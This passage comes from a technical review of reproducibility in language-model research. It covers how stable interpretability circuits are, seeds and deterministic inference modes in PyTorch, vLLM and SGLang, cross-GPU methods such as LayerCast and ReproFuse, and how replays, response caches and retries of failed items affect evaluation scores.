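This came to 73.2%. The most common claim, from 41.1% of the combinations, was that the task depends on many components, mostly in early layers, followed by a few components, mostly in late layers, at 28.5%. The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04.

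Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, 27.5% of pairs led to different claims. Random circuits of matching sizes disagreed in 42.3% of pairs, so the search methods find something real. But even with size fixed and left out of the claim, two analysts would disagree on the layers in 27.1% of cases.

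To test whether the circuits were different versions of the same mechanism, Mahale compared which examples each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on about 60% of examples, which is almost exactly the agreement expected by chance given their overall accuracies, so they were not interchangeable.

The seed in this study selects the prompts. Requiring all analysts to use the same seed lowered the total of 73.2% by only 0.09 percentage points. Requiring the same measure of success lowered it by almost 14 points, more than fixing any other choice did.

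The seed's tiny effect does not contradict Méloux and colleagues' results. Mahale's figure measures how much disagreement disappears when the prompts are fixed but everything else still varies, not how often a circuit changes when an analyst keeps every setting the same and draws new prompts.

The 73.2% also depends on which options Mahale included and how often each one produced a circuit. Just over half of the surviving combinations used the same measure of success, instead of the planned quarter. Real analysts may favor the default settings and so agree more often. The study covers one small model and one task, so the percentage may be quite different for others.

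### Can a method guarantee a stable circuit?

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a way to remove the parts of a circuit that depend on particular examples. Their procedure works with existing search methods:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability *p*.
2. Search for a circuit in what remains.
3. Repeat this about 1,000 times.
4. Keep a component if it appears in more than a share *τ* of the circuits, allowing for sampling error.

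The procedure certifies a component as outside the circuit if it is absent equally often. It makes no decision about the rest and leaves them out. With 99.9% confidence, the decisions about certified components would stay the same after any *r* additions, deletions or replacements in the dataset, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋.

With the default values for image models, *p* = 0.6 and *τ* = 0.95, the formula gives log(0.55)/log(0.6), or 1.17. This rounds down to 1, so the guarantee covers a change to one example. Deleting 90% of the examples in each round instead of 60% would extend the guarantee to five changes, but each search would have much less data. Anani and colleagues reached guarantees of up to 59 changes with larger datasets.

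In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits were smaller than the standard ones and just as accurate. For indirect object identification, the standard method needed 30% of the model's edges to reach its best accuracy, while the certified version needed 12.9%. For the task with years, they needed 4% and 1%. All four circuits scored 100% on new prompts of the same type. The procedure took only about 2.4 times as long as a single search because the software reused most of the calculations. Anani and colleagues also report that certified circuits converge when the procedure is rerun with different random seeds.

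This addresses the problem of a few unusual prompts well, but it only partly addresses the resampling results. A bootstrap sample normally leaves out about 37% of the original examples, far more than the guarantee covers in the default setting. Certified circuits may still be more stable under resampling in practice, but the formula does not guarantee it.

The guarantee also applies only to one search method with fixed settings, so two analysts using different methods could get different certified circuits. A method that returned the same wrong circuit for every dataset would pass easily, so researchers still have to test whether a certified circuit explains the model's behavior.

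### Using reruns to judge a training effect

Interpretability researchers often compare a model before and after further training and attribute the difference to the type of training. They usually run that training only once, and another seed might give a different result.

Xu found that interpretability results can differ greatly between copies of a small model trained with different seeds. All six copies of the 51-million-parameter model learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text, but the analysis pointed to four heads in the first layer of one copy and to sets of heads in the later layers of the other five.

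Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) used the difference between training reruns as a baseline in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They started with the open model Qwen3-1.7B and a tool that breaks each activation into a small number of active features. They built a graph linking features in one layer to features in a later layer that were often active on the same text, and kept the 10,000 strongest links.

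Several copies of the model were each trained for 29 steps with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. The distance between two graphs is 1 − J, where J is the Jaccard similarity of their links. The distance between the original model and the trained copies was 0.057 to 0.061, equivalent to replacing about 300 of the 10,000 links. Between pairs of copies trained with different seeds, it was 0.034 to 0.038, or about 180 links. Changing the seed could therefore produce a difference more than half as large as the apparent effect of training.

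Still, all the trained copies were farther from the original model than from each other, and the result was the same in Llama-3.1-8B. The average distance from the original was 17.8 standard deviations above the average distance between reruns. This sounds like overwhelming evidence, but Chen and colleagues show that it cannot be converted into a tiny p-value. Suppose the original model were just another run of the same process. With four trained copies, there would be five models in total, and each would have a one-in-five chance of being the odd one out. In general, *k* reruns alone can give at best

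p ≤ 1 / (k + 1),

however large the difference is. Reaching the usual 5% level takes 19 reruns. The team later trained 20 copies, and all of them were outside the range, which gives a p-value of at most 1/21.

Two other training methods, direct preference optimization (DPO) and a light form of reinforcement learning, gave less clear results. In DPO, the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. With both methods, the trained copies were about as far from the original as from each other. Chen and colleagues call these results non-detections, because the copies might all share a real change that the comparison misses.

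The DPO results give some reason to take that possibility seriously. After 29 steps, each copy differed from the original by about 160 to 180 links. If the copies had changed independently, any two should differ by about 340 links, but they differed by only 154 to 170, so they had many changes in common. Training may have caused these shared changes, or the same weak links may be the first to drop out of the top 10,000 whenever the model changes at all.

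The choice of GPU also affected the DPO results, which led Chen and colleagues to withdraw their claim that DPO's effect grew with training. In their earlier analysis, the number of copies outside the rerun range rose from none of four after 12 steps to two after 29 and four after 60. However, the team had built the original model's graph on a different GPU architecture from most of the others, and rebuilding a graph on another architecture moved it about as far as changing the training seed did. With all graphs built on one architecture, the counts were three, one and three.

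## What do fixed seeds, deterministic modes and batch-invariant kernels guarantee?

A fixed seed makes random choices repeatable. PyTorch's deterministic algorithms also make the calculation repeatable, as long as its inputs keep the same shape. Batch-invariant kernels remove that condition, so the result for one prompt should no longer depend on how many other prompts the server is processing. Most of these guarantees hold only while the GPU type and software version stay the same, and production software doesn't always meet them even then.

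### What a seed fixes

A pseudorandom generator turns each seed into a fixed sequence of numbers, which a program uses one at a time. With seed 0, Python's built-in generator starts with 0.84, 0.76, 0.42 and 0.26. Suppose a model answers three yes-or-no questions, giving "yes" a probability of 0.6 each time, and the software picks "yes" if the next number is below 0.6. With seed 0, the answers are no, no and yes.

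Suppose someone changes the harness so that it draws one random number before the first question, perhaps to pick a solved example. The questions then get 0.76, 0.42 and 0.26, and the second answer becomes yes, although the seed, model and questions are the same. Changing the order of the questions also gives each question a different number. With longer answers, the shift can start in the middle of a test. If the first answer grows by one token, it uses one more number, which changes the draws for every later question.

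A typical harness has several random number generators. According to PyTorch, torch.manual_seed seeds PyTorch's generator on both CPU and GPU. Python and the numerical library NumPy have their own generators, which must be seeded separately. Some libraries also create separate NumPy generators that NumPy's global seed does not affect, and programs that load data in parallel have to seed each process. If a harness shuffles the questions with Python's generator and chooses solved examples with NumPy's, but the team sets only PyTorch's seed, the prompts can differ in every run, even under greedy decoding.

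The seed setting in vLLM covers the Python, NumPy and PyTorch random number generators. vLLM's *Reproducibility* explains that it defaults to 0, so sampled answers can repeat from run to run even if the user never chose a seed. A team that restarts vLLM five times to measure sampling noise will underestimate the noise unless it changes the seed each time, because the runs will mostly repeat the same draws.

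Some servers avoid a shared sequence altogether. Gond and colleagues describe a sampling function in SGLang, another widely used serving program, that adds random noise to each logit and then takes the highest total:

token = the *i* with the largest z(i)/T + G(i), where G(i) = −ln(−ln u(i)).

If each u(i) is a random number between 0 and 1, this selects every token with the same probability as ordinary sampling. SGLang computes the noise with a hash function, a fixed formula that turns the request's seed into random-looking numbers, so other requests can't change which numbers it gets. But the logits still have to match between runs. If rounding changes them slightly and the two highest totals are almost equal, the seeded sample can change, just as a greedy choice can.

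### PyTorch's deterministic algorithms

The PyTorch setting torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True) applies to operations whose results can vary between runs on identical inputs. PyTorch switches to a deterministic version of the operation if one exists, and otherwise stops with an error that identifies the operation. For example, it replaces one form of sparse matrix multiplication with a deterministic version, but may stop at an operation that adds values at chosen positions of a tensor.

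The setting has little effect on a plain forward pass. Cankaya's repeated runs were already bit-identical without it, and PyTorch lists the forward pass of all four of its attention implementations as deterministic. The backward pass can vary by default in three of the four. The setting makes two of these deterministic and disables the third, which is useful for interpretability methods that compute gradients, such as distributed alignment search when it searches for a direction. With warn_only=True, however, PyTorch only gives a warning, and the attention code stays nondeterministic.

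Matrix multiplication may also require setting the environment variable `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG` to `:4096:8` or `:16:8` before the program starts. PyTorch usually passes this work to NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, which stores intermediate results in an area of GPU memory called a workspace. When several streams of work run on the GPU at once, cuBLAS can choose different internal methods in different runs because of how it assigns this memory. Either value prevents this, but `:4096:8` uses about 24 megabytes more GPU memory and `:16:8` may be slower.

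None of these settings makes the result independent of the input's shape. In Thinking Machines' matrix test, one row gave different results alone and among 2,048 rows, and it would still do so with all of these settings turned on. PyTorch also doesn't guarantee bitwise identical results from its different attention implementations, so a rerun has to use the same one as the original run.

A researcher who processes saved texts in batches can work within these limits by keeping the batch size, order and padding the same across runs. This is harder with serving software that forms the batches itself.

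### What vLLM requires

By default, vLLM puts speed ahead of reproducibility. Its documentation gives two ways to get repeatable results in offline mode, where a script submits all the prompts at the start. The first is to set VLLM_ENABLE_V1_MULTIPROCESSING to 0, which makes the scheduling deterministic. The same list of prompts should then run in the same batches each time, so the kernels don't need to be batch-invariant.

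This guarantee holds only when the whole list of prompts is rerun. A team that reruns only the 20 questions its model got wrong will create different batches and may get different answers. A change in free GPU memory could also affect the batches. With this setting, vLLM also runs in the same process as the user's script and resets the script's random number generators. Code that draws random numbers after loading the model can then get the same numbers every time, even if its author wanted new ones.

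The second way is to turn on batch-invariant kernels. In online mode, where requests arrive at a server one by one, this is the only option. Both ways require the same hardware and the same version of vLLM.

The batch-invariant mode is still in beta, according to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*. It works on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onwards and on some AMD and Intel hardware. The tested models include Llama 3.1, several sizes of Qwen3, and DeepSeek-R1. If several GPUs share a layer, vLLM adds their partial results in a fixed order, although this doesn't yet work for vectors of certain unusual sizes. With a seed for each request, the mode is meant to make sampled answers repeatable as well as greedy ones.

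### Seeds for hosted models

Companies that host models promise less. OpenAI introduced a seed setting for two models in November 2023. Its guide *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), now archived, described the results as "(mostly) consistent". OpenAI's *Advanced usage* still tells users of the Chat Completions interface to send the same seed, prompt and settings to get "(mostly) deterministic" outputs.

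OpenAI may be phasing out the seed setting. In the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer reports that the newer Responses interface has no seed and that the one in Chat Completions is marked as deprecated. This is one user's observation, not an announcement from OpenAI.

Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* promises only a "best effort" to repeat a response when the seed is fixed, and says that changing the model or temperature can change the response. Microsoft's *reproducible output*, which covers OpenAI models in Microsoft's cloud, also uses the phrase "best effort" and calls the feature a preview. It says responses generally become less deterministic when the user allows more output tokens, which fits the earlier finding that longer answers are more likely to diverge.

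OpenAI and Microsoft also return a system fingerprint, a code for the configuration that produced the answer. If the code differs between two runs, the company has changed something. A matching code is weaker evidence that conditions were the same, because it does not reflect how many other requests the server was handling. The code is still worth saving with each answer, since users have few other ways to detect configuration changes.

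### How batch-invariant kernels work

A batch-invariant kernel must keep the same order of addition at every batch size, but it can use different methods for sums of different lengths. It can add 4,096 numbers one way and 8,192 another, because the length of a sum depends on the model and not on the other requests.

For RMSNorm, the simplest solution is to always process each vector entirely on one core, even in small batches, which finish quickly anyway. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines compiled one kernel configuration and used it for all shapes. This was about 20% slower than cuBLAS, with the largest slowdowns at very small batch sizes.

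Attention needs two changes. The first is to write new tokens into the KV cache before the calculation starts, so that the kernel handles them together with the cached ones. The second is to split a long text into parts of a fixed size rather than into a fixed number of parts. With a size of 256, for example, 1,000 tokens become three parts of 256 and one of 232 instead of four parts of 250.

Fixing the number of parts at four would still let the order of addition change. Suppose the server processes the 1,000th token on its own in one run and together with the next 200 tokens in another. With four equal parts, the boundaries fall every 250 tokens in the first run and every 300 in the second, so the order of addition for the 1,000th token changes. With parts of 256 tokens, the boundaries within the first 1,000 tokens are at 256, 512 and 768 in both runs.

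Thinking Machines measured how much determinism slows inference by having Qwen3-8B produce 1,000 answers of 90 to 110 tokens each on one GPU. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42, which is 62% longer than standard vLLM. Much of the remaining delay came from attention code that nobody had fully optimized, so these figures describe an early demonstration, and the slowdown could change with further optimization.

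Gond and colleagues found a similar range of slowdowns in SGLang's deterministic mode. Offline throughput was 24% to 36% lower than in the normal mode, depending on prompt and answer length. In a test of matrix multiplication alone, with matrices from Llama-3.1-8B, the Thinking Machines kernel reached 194 trillion operations per second, 63% less than the 527 trillion of cuBLAS. Thinking Machines measured a loss of 20%, so the slowdown depends on the matrices and the GPU.

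Some software may be batch-invariant without these changes. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty repeated their forward-pass test on an Apple computer and got bit-identical outputs at the same shapes that had produced token flips with NVIDIA's software. Batch dependence therefore comes from how programmers write fast kernels and is not an unavoidable result of floating-point numbers.

### Do the deterministic modes keep their promise?

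Besides varying the batch size, a server may process a long prompt in several pieces (chunked prefill) or reuse the cache from an earlier request that began with the same text. Under Qin and colleagues' definition, inference is deterministic only if none of these choices can change the logits. In September 2026, they tested vLLM 0.28.0, SGLang 0.5.19 and Vosti, an engine they had built for the purpose, against this definition.

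They used bf16 on a single H200 GPU and compared complete logit vectors in four situations:

- the same prompt alone and in batches of different sizes and orders (296 pairs)
- the same prompt in one piece and in several pieces (90 pairs)
- the same text, first as the model generated it and then as part of a prompt (384 pairs)
- the same prompt with and without a cached beginning (14 pairs)

They tested each program's deterministic mode with two attention kernels, FlashAttention 3 and one written in Triton, a language for GPU programs. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four combinations of program and kernel matched in every pair. The fourth, SGLang with the Triton kernel, matched in all the tests of batches and pieces and in 13 of 14 comparisons with a cached beginning, but in only 3 of 384 comparisons between generated and prompt text.

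On Gemma 3 4B, all four combinations had mismatches in every test. The table shows the number of matching pairs.

| Software and attention kernel | Batches (of 296) | Pieces (of 90) | Generated or prompt (of 384) | Cached beginning (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
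| SGLang, default | 81 | 42 | 5 | 2 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
| Vosti | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

Qin and colleagues traced some of the mismatches to the sliding window in some of Gemma's layers. Whether FlashAttention 3 applies the window depends on a text-length limit for the whole batch, and this also affects which version of the kernel runs. A short prompt can therefore get a different result when a long one shares its batch. In SGLang's Triton code, prefill and decode use different algorithms, so their results can differ however the server forms its batches.

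Most small changes in the logits leave the top token the same, so these results don't show that the generated texts differed. The results are also consistent with vLLM's documentation, whose list of tested models includes Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3. According to the list, the developers left out the test that compares decode with prefill for one model with a sliding window. But a user would be wrong to assume that the deterministic mode works for every model.

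The earlier advice was to save generated text and run it through the model again before applying a probe. This guarantees that the words match, but the comparison of generated and prompt text shows that the activations may still differ slightly from the original ones, even in a deterministic mode.

### The proof behind Vosti

A test can only cover the cases someone thought of, so Qin and colleagues also gave a two-part proof that Vosti meets their definition.

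One part covers the engine, the code that schedules requests and manages the cache. The team used Verus, a tool that checks proofs about programs written in the language Rust. The central step shows that every entry in the cache is bit-identical to the value the model would compute from the same text with an empty cache. If W is the fixed configuration and h the text of a request so far, it follows that

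logits = Forward(W, h),

where Forward is a run that starts with an empty cache. Now take two requests with the same prompt and the same sampler state. Their first logits are equal, so they get the same first token. Their texts are then equal again, and the argument repeats for every later token.

This part assumes that each kernel always returns the same output for the same input row. The other part proves that assumption with a program that analyzes the kernels. The program compares two calls to the same kernel, for example one with a single row and one with the same row among 32. It pairs up the operations that affect this row and checks that both calls run them in the same order on equal inputs. In attention, one call may process extra blocks of tokens that the row is not allowed to use, and the program shows that these blocks don't change the row's running totals.

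The guarantee depends on unproved assumptions, including that the compiler and GPU work correctly and that certain values in the attention calculation are never infinite. It applies to one GPU with a fixed configuration. Vosti doesn't yet support mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. In tests of seven Llama and Gemma models, all 5,488 pairs of logit vectors matched.

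Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes but processed prompts more slowly. In simulated conversations with long answers, it finished 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as those modes. Its stronger guarantee still reduces speed, since it was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and the default modes of both programs.

### Four other approaches

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request and don't make results match when the GPU changes. Four other methods address one or both of these problems. LLM-42, from Gond and colleagues, checks tokens after they are generated. LayerCast, the less resource-intensive form of fp32 mentioned earlier, makes rounding errors smaller. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to LayerCast called ReproFuse, which also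 fixes the order of addition. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained the model to make fewer close choices between tokens.

| Method | What it changes | What it guarantees | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-42 | Checks tokens in groups of fixed size and redoes those that differ | Same tokens for chosen requests, on the same type of GPU | Up to 11% of tokens computed again, plus the checks |
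| LayerCast | Stores weights in 16 bits but calculates in fp32 | Nothing strictly, but tokens rarely differ, even between GPU types | Reads twice as much weight data as bf16 |
| ReproFuse | Calculates in fp32 with a fixed order of addition | Same bits from the linear layers on A100, L40S and H100 | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast |
| Margin fine-tuning | Trains the model to widen the lead of its top token | Nothing strictly, but fewer texts differ | 1.3 to 2.9 points of accuracy |

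**LLM-42** first generates tokens with the normal fast kernels. Suppose it has one confirmed token and then produces three more. To check them, the model processes all four together, much as it would a prompt, which produces a second version of the three new tokens plus a fourth. If all three match, LLM-42 accepts all four. If the first matches but the second doesn't, it keeps the first, takes the second from the check and discards the rest. Each check therefore adds at least one token. The check also replaces the cache entries from the fast run, which could differ slightly even when the tokens match.

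LLM-42's check gives the same result every time because it always processes the same number of tokens, using dummy tokens to fill any gaps. Most kernels add numbers in the same order whenever the shape is the same, so LLM-42 needs few new kernels. Checking tokens in larger groups is more efficient, but each mismatch means recomputing more tokens. For single requests, Gond and colleagues had to recompute 6.8% of tokens with groups of 32 and 46.4% with groups of 256. They therefore check small groups from several requests at once.

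LLM-42's main advantage is that users can ask for determinism one request at a time. In one test, a server with 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed determinism, SGLang had to switch all of them to slower kernels and the speed fell to 415, compared with 911 for LLM-42. This would suit a company that audits a few answers on a busy server. When every request needed determinism, LLM-42 was still faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight offline workloads. LLM-42 can't yet share cached text between requests, which would slow down a benchmark whose prompts all begin with the same solved examples.

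**LayerCast** and **ReproFuse** are for comparing results across different types of GPU. Cooper and colleagues ran three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks with greedy decoding, using an A100, an L40S and an H100. In bf16, between 31% and 100% of the answers differed between at least two of the GPUs. With LayerCast, at most 0.51% differed, and none differed in seven of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

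LayerCast doesn't reach zero every time because cuBLAS still selects different kernels on different GPUs. Cooper and colleagues explain the remaining differences with a simple model. For gaps below about 0.1, the share of tokens whose top two logits are less than *x* apart is roughly ρ*x*, where ρ is between 0.06 and 0.17. If a change of GPU shifts the gap by a typical amount Δ, half of these shifts favor the second token, so the chance of a flip is about

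p = ½ · ρ · Δ,

and, as in the earlier estimate for batch size, the chance that an answer of L tokens differs is 1 − (1 − p)^L.

With ρ = 0.1 and the typical bf16 shift of 0.063, *p* is about 0.3%, and 61% of 300-token answers would differ. With LayerCast, the shift is around 0.00002 and *p* is about one in a million, so 0.03% of 300-token answers and 1% of 10,000-token answers would differ. Increasing precision tenfold cuts the number of flips to a tenth, but no precision removes them completely.

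ReproFuse therefore makes the calculation identical instead of more precise. It avoids tensor cores, whose internal rounding varies between GPU generations, and uses only ordinary arithmetic units, which follow the same published standard on every GPU. It splits each sum into a number of parts that depends only on the sum's length, and adds the parts in a fixed order. It doesn't choose kernels by timing them on the machine. When Cooper and colleagues tried this, the same kernel was fastest on all three GPUs for only three of nine matrix shapes.

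In a direct test of seven matrix multiplications, ReproFuse gave the same bits on all three GPUs every time, while LayerCast never did. In the full benchmarks, only one answer differed in wording, a GSM8K solution by Qwen3-4B that reached the same final result on all three GPUs. The difference came from the H100's attention kernel, which ReproFuse doesn't replace. ReproFuse comes very close to matching text across these GPUs, but researchers who need identical activations can't rely on it yet. It is faster than LayerCast mainly because it reads the weights in 16 bits and converts them inside the GPU's cores, while LayerCast first writes a full fp32 copy to memory.

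Users who choose ordinary fp32 should also check which arithmetic their GPU uses. Cooper and colleagues warn that recent NVIDIA cards may run fp32 matrix multiplications in TF32, a format that rounds the inputs to 10 fraction bits. PyTorch has a switch to turn this off, but the switch doesn't affect kernels written in Triton.

**Margin fine-tuning** adds a penalty to the usual training objective. If *g* is the gap between the top two logits, the model minimizes

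loss = ordinary loss + λ · max(0, m − g),

so it pays a penalty whenever the gap is smaller than the margin *m*. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty first measured how far batching moved the gap, took the value that 99.9% of the changes stayed below, and set *m* to twice that value. The factor of two covers the case where the top logit falls and the second one rises.

They compared this with the GSM8K fine-tuning described earlier, which had no penalty. The penalty reduced token flips from 197 to 128 and the share of answers that differed from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy dropped from 35.9% to 33.1%. Smaller margins lowered accuracy less but prevented fewer flips.

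The remaining flips happened at the same typical gap as before, 0.125, because training doesn't change the rounding errors. The benefit disappeared on programming problems, so training had made the model more decisive only on the kind of text it was trained on. All the training experiments used models with about half a billion parameters or fewer. A developer might accept this trade-off when building a new model, but the method can't help anyone reproduce an existing result, because fine-tuning produces a different model.

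### When the prompt changes by itself

All of these methods assume that both runs start with the same tokens. Cooper and colleagues found that their first tests with Llama 3.2 violated this assumption. The model's standard prompt template inserts the current date, so a series of runs that continued past midnight used two different prompts. In some comparisons, the date change made up to 37.6% of the answers differ where none would have otherwise, and the effect looked exactly like a difference between GPUs. The team then fixed the date in every run.

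Saving and comparing the prompt tokens would have revealed this mistake, but a stricter deterministic mode would not have, because the software correctly gave different results for different inputs. The same check helps with agents, whose prompts include the output of their tools. If a command prints the time or a search returns new results, the model receives a different input at the next step, and no serving software setting can make the two runs match.

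## Which steps does a rerun repeat?

Settings that make a model deterministic matter only if the rerun calls the model, and many reruns don't. Researchers use "rerun" for four operations, each starting later in the pipeline than the last. The later an operation starts, the less computation it needs and the fewer errors it can reveal.

| Operation | Errors it can catch | Errors it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
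| Generate every answer again | A model that has changed; answers that depend on the batch, the hardware or sampling | Mistakes that every run repeats, such as a wrong prompt |
| Replay saved answers through the code | Prompts or code that have changed; missing records | A model that would now answer differently |
| Grade saved answers again | Faults in answer extraction or scoring, if someone corrects the rule; a grading model that varies | Wrong prompts; answers that hit a length limit |
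| Recompute totals from saved verdicts | Arithmetic mistakes; missing items; a wrong denominator | Wrong verdicts |

Software tools use these words inconsistently. In Comet's *Resume an interrupted evaluation*, "replaying" means running the items that did not finish, which calls the model again.

Grading again takes little compute and can change a score greatly. *Writability and the Pathway* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-2 on 50 questions, each given with the fact that answered it. GPT-2 got 2 right under a strict rule that accepted only the bare answer, and 49 under a loose rule that accepted any text containing the answer. The strict rule rejected "In 1380.", for example, because it expected "1380". The loose rule can accept a false statement if it contains the expected words.

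Inspect's *Scoring Workflow* describes a command that grades a saved log without generating new answers. By default it adds the new scores next to the old ones, so a user can compare two rules or several grading models on the same answers. In lm-evaluation-harness, the option `--predict_only` saves the answers and leaves the grading for later.

The saved records limit which steps can be repeated without running the model. With Gao and colleagues' records, a reviewer can regrade the texts and check the arithmetic on stored log-probabilities, but needs the model to recompute the log-probabilities. Interpretability experiments have a similar limit, since activations are often not saved because they take up so much space. Khatri had stored them, and so could retrain every probe without running the language models.

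### A replay of 4,916 runs

In *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, Nakajima (2026) had GPT-4.1 play strategic games, mainly the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the main experiment, each prompt began with one of 16 short descriptions of a person. Anyone can download the records and verify 4,916 runs with a single command, without calling a model. The command replays the records to reproduce 4,896 runs byte for byte, and calculates the other 20, which are baselines that involve no language model, from scratch.

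According to Nakajima, when the program replays the earliest of the three groups of runs, it rebuilds each prompt and looks up the saved answer by the prompt's hash, a short code computed from its text. It then extracts the player's move, recalculates the payoffs, and checks the number of random draws and model calls. The lookup would fail if someone had edited the prompt template since the original run. The replay would not reveal an error that was in the payoff formula from the start, because it would produce the same wrong payoffs.

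The replay covers only completed runs. In the later two groups, 24 requests to the provider got no full response, and Nakajima excluded the runs containing them from the 4,916. Nakajima points out that a replay can't rule out that the records were changed before publication. Because the model sampled its answers, mostly at temperature 0.7 and without a known seed at the provider, the replay also doesn't show how much a new set of answers would differ.

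New calls to a model revealed a problem that no replay could have found. Nakajima regularly repeated ten checks on a second model, Google's Gemini, using a model name that did not specify a version. At first all ten matched the baseline, but later only six or seven did. GPT-4.1 continued to match on all ten.

The most important error was in the statistics. For one of the 16 descriptions, cooperation in the first round rose from 33% to 75% when the stated chance of another round rose from 10% to 90%. The original analysis treated this as evidence that the model responded to incentives. Outside reviewers noticed that the analysis had searched many combinations of description and wording without correcting for the number of attempts. Replaying the original analysis would have repeated this mistake. Nakajima tried three corrections on the saved data, without new model calls. Two gave p-values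 of 0.059 and 0.043, and under the strictest one this description no longer qualified for the test. Nakajima now calls the result a target for replication.

### Repeating three samples out of 320

*Does the way we write a theory change the program* reports a much smaller repair. The study ran each of its 320 model-written programs on a fixed set of inputs, once in forward order and once in reverse. This step didn't use a model. In the second of two such stages, 3 of the 640 runs stopped because a check on some stored files exceeded its 30-second limit.

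The check was the same for every program and ran before the software read anything about the individual sample. Successful runs within ten minutes of the failures took a median of 568 seconds, compared with 256 for the rest of the stage, so the computer was probably overloaded. The author repeated only the three failed runs.

Those runs had never finished, so there was no earlier result to compare with. The author instead ran the three samples once more in a fresh process, and the output arrays were byte-identical. The author did not rerun the programs for the other 317 samples, but recomputed their 1,268 hashes, four per sample, and found them all unchanged. This confirms that the repair did not alter the existing files. The forward and reverse runs are better evidence that the programs are deterministic, because they agreed byte for byte for all 320 samples in both stages.

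Rerunning only the failures was harmless here because the time limit was unrelated to what a program would output, and a deterministic program can't get a better result by running again. The author also kept records of the failed attempts. One of the study's 13 validity checks required every run to succeed the first time, and the paper reports that this stage failed that check. The paper recommends that future studies set a limited retry policy in advance.

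### When a cache answers instead of the model

A response cache stores the model's answer to each request. When the same request comes up again, the harness returns the stored answer instead of calling the model. This is useful when developing a scoring rule, but it also makes a second run match the first even if the model would now answer differently.

lm-evaluation-harness caches answers only if the user gives it a cache file, according to its *Entry Points*. The code in its *LM Base Class* identifies each request by a hash of the request's type and arguments, such as the prompt and generation settings. It reuses stored answers and sends only the remaining requests to the model, but it skips the cache for sampled answers. The cache therefore affects greedy runs, where a team is most likely to take matching texts as evidence of determinism.

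This hash doesn't cover the model, the number format or the batch size. If a team switches from bf16 to fp32 but keeps the same cache file, the harness returns the bf16 answers, and the two formats appear to agree perfectly. A similarly named option, `--cache_requests`, stores only the prepared prompts, so the model still runs.

Inspect's cache is also optional, but it checks more before reusing an answer. According to Inspect's *Caching*, it checks the model's name and address, the prompt, the generation settings, the available tools and the epoch (the number of the repetition within a run). Five repetitions within one run therefore get separate answers, but a second run a day later gets the same five again, because stored answers last a week by default. If a name such as gpt-5.5 starts to refer to a newer version of the model, the cache can keep returning the old version's answers until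 they expire. Inspect recommends using names that include the version's date.

The number of model calls shows whether a rerun generated new answers. A team that wants to test the model can turn the response cache off or start with an empty one. With a provider's prompt caching, the model still writes a new answer, because that cache only saves work on the prompt.

A cache can also turn a rerun into a partial retry. The *Response Cache* in lmms-eval, a harness for models that process images and other media, does not store empty answers, so a second run can give the model another attempt at only those items.

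### Retrying only the failures

Many tools can rerun only the items that failed or didn't finish. Inspect's *Handling Errors* describes a command, `eval-retry`, that keeps the finished items of an interrupted run and runs only the rest. LangChain, which makes software for building and testing language model applications, recommends retrying only the failed examples after network problems or rate limits.

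This can raise the score if hard tasks crash more often. Suppose a benchmark has 50 short tasks and 50 long ones. An agent solves 80% of the short tasks and never crashes on them. On each long task, it has a 20% chance of succeeding, 40% of submitting a wrong solution and 40% of crashing. On average, the first run gives 40 + 10 = 50 successes and 20 crashes. The score depends on how the team handles those crashes.

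| Treatment of the 20 crashed attempts | Average successes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| Retry each one once | 54 of 100 | 54% |
| Retry until each one finishes | 56.7 of 100 | 56.7% |
| Leave them out | 50 of 80 | 62.5% |

The third row adds 20/3 successes because an attempt at a long task succeeds with probability 0.2/0.6, or one third, if it doesn't crash.

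Whether 56.7% is fair depends on the cause of the crashes. If an unreliable network stops good and bad attempts equally often, 56.7% is the score the agent would have had on a reliable one. If the agent crashes only when it is already on the wrong track, as was mostly the case in Anthropic's tests with tight memory limits, preventing every crash would still give 50%. The retries then add 6.7 points by giving some failed attempts a second chance that the others don't get. Leaving out the crashed attempts gives too high a score in either case, because all of them were on long tasks.

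By default, Inspect stops the evaluation at the first error, but a user can set it to tolerate errors in a share of the items, such as 10%. Under Inspect's *Scoring Policy*, an item with a verdict counts in the denominator, while an item whose scoring fails gets no score. With `--score-on-error`, Inspect grades whatever an agent had produced before it crashed, and with `--retry-on-error`, it tries the item again.

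Inspect's documentation warns that retries can shift the results in this way and advises checking that retried items don't do significantly better or worse than others. That check could miss the problem in the example, because the retried tasks would succeed a third of the time, just like the long tasks that finished on the first attempt. Reporting the score before and after retries is more informative. Inspect saves the original errors of each retried item, so a team can calculate both scores.

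### Resuming after a crash

Resuming an interrupted run can change results even if every item ends up with exactly one complete answer. The server groups the unfinished prompts into new batches, which may change some greedy answers, as in any partial rerun.

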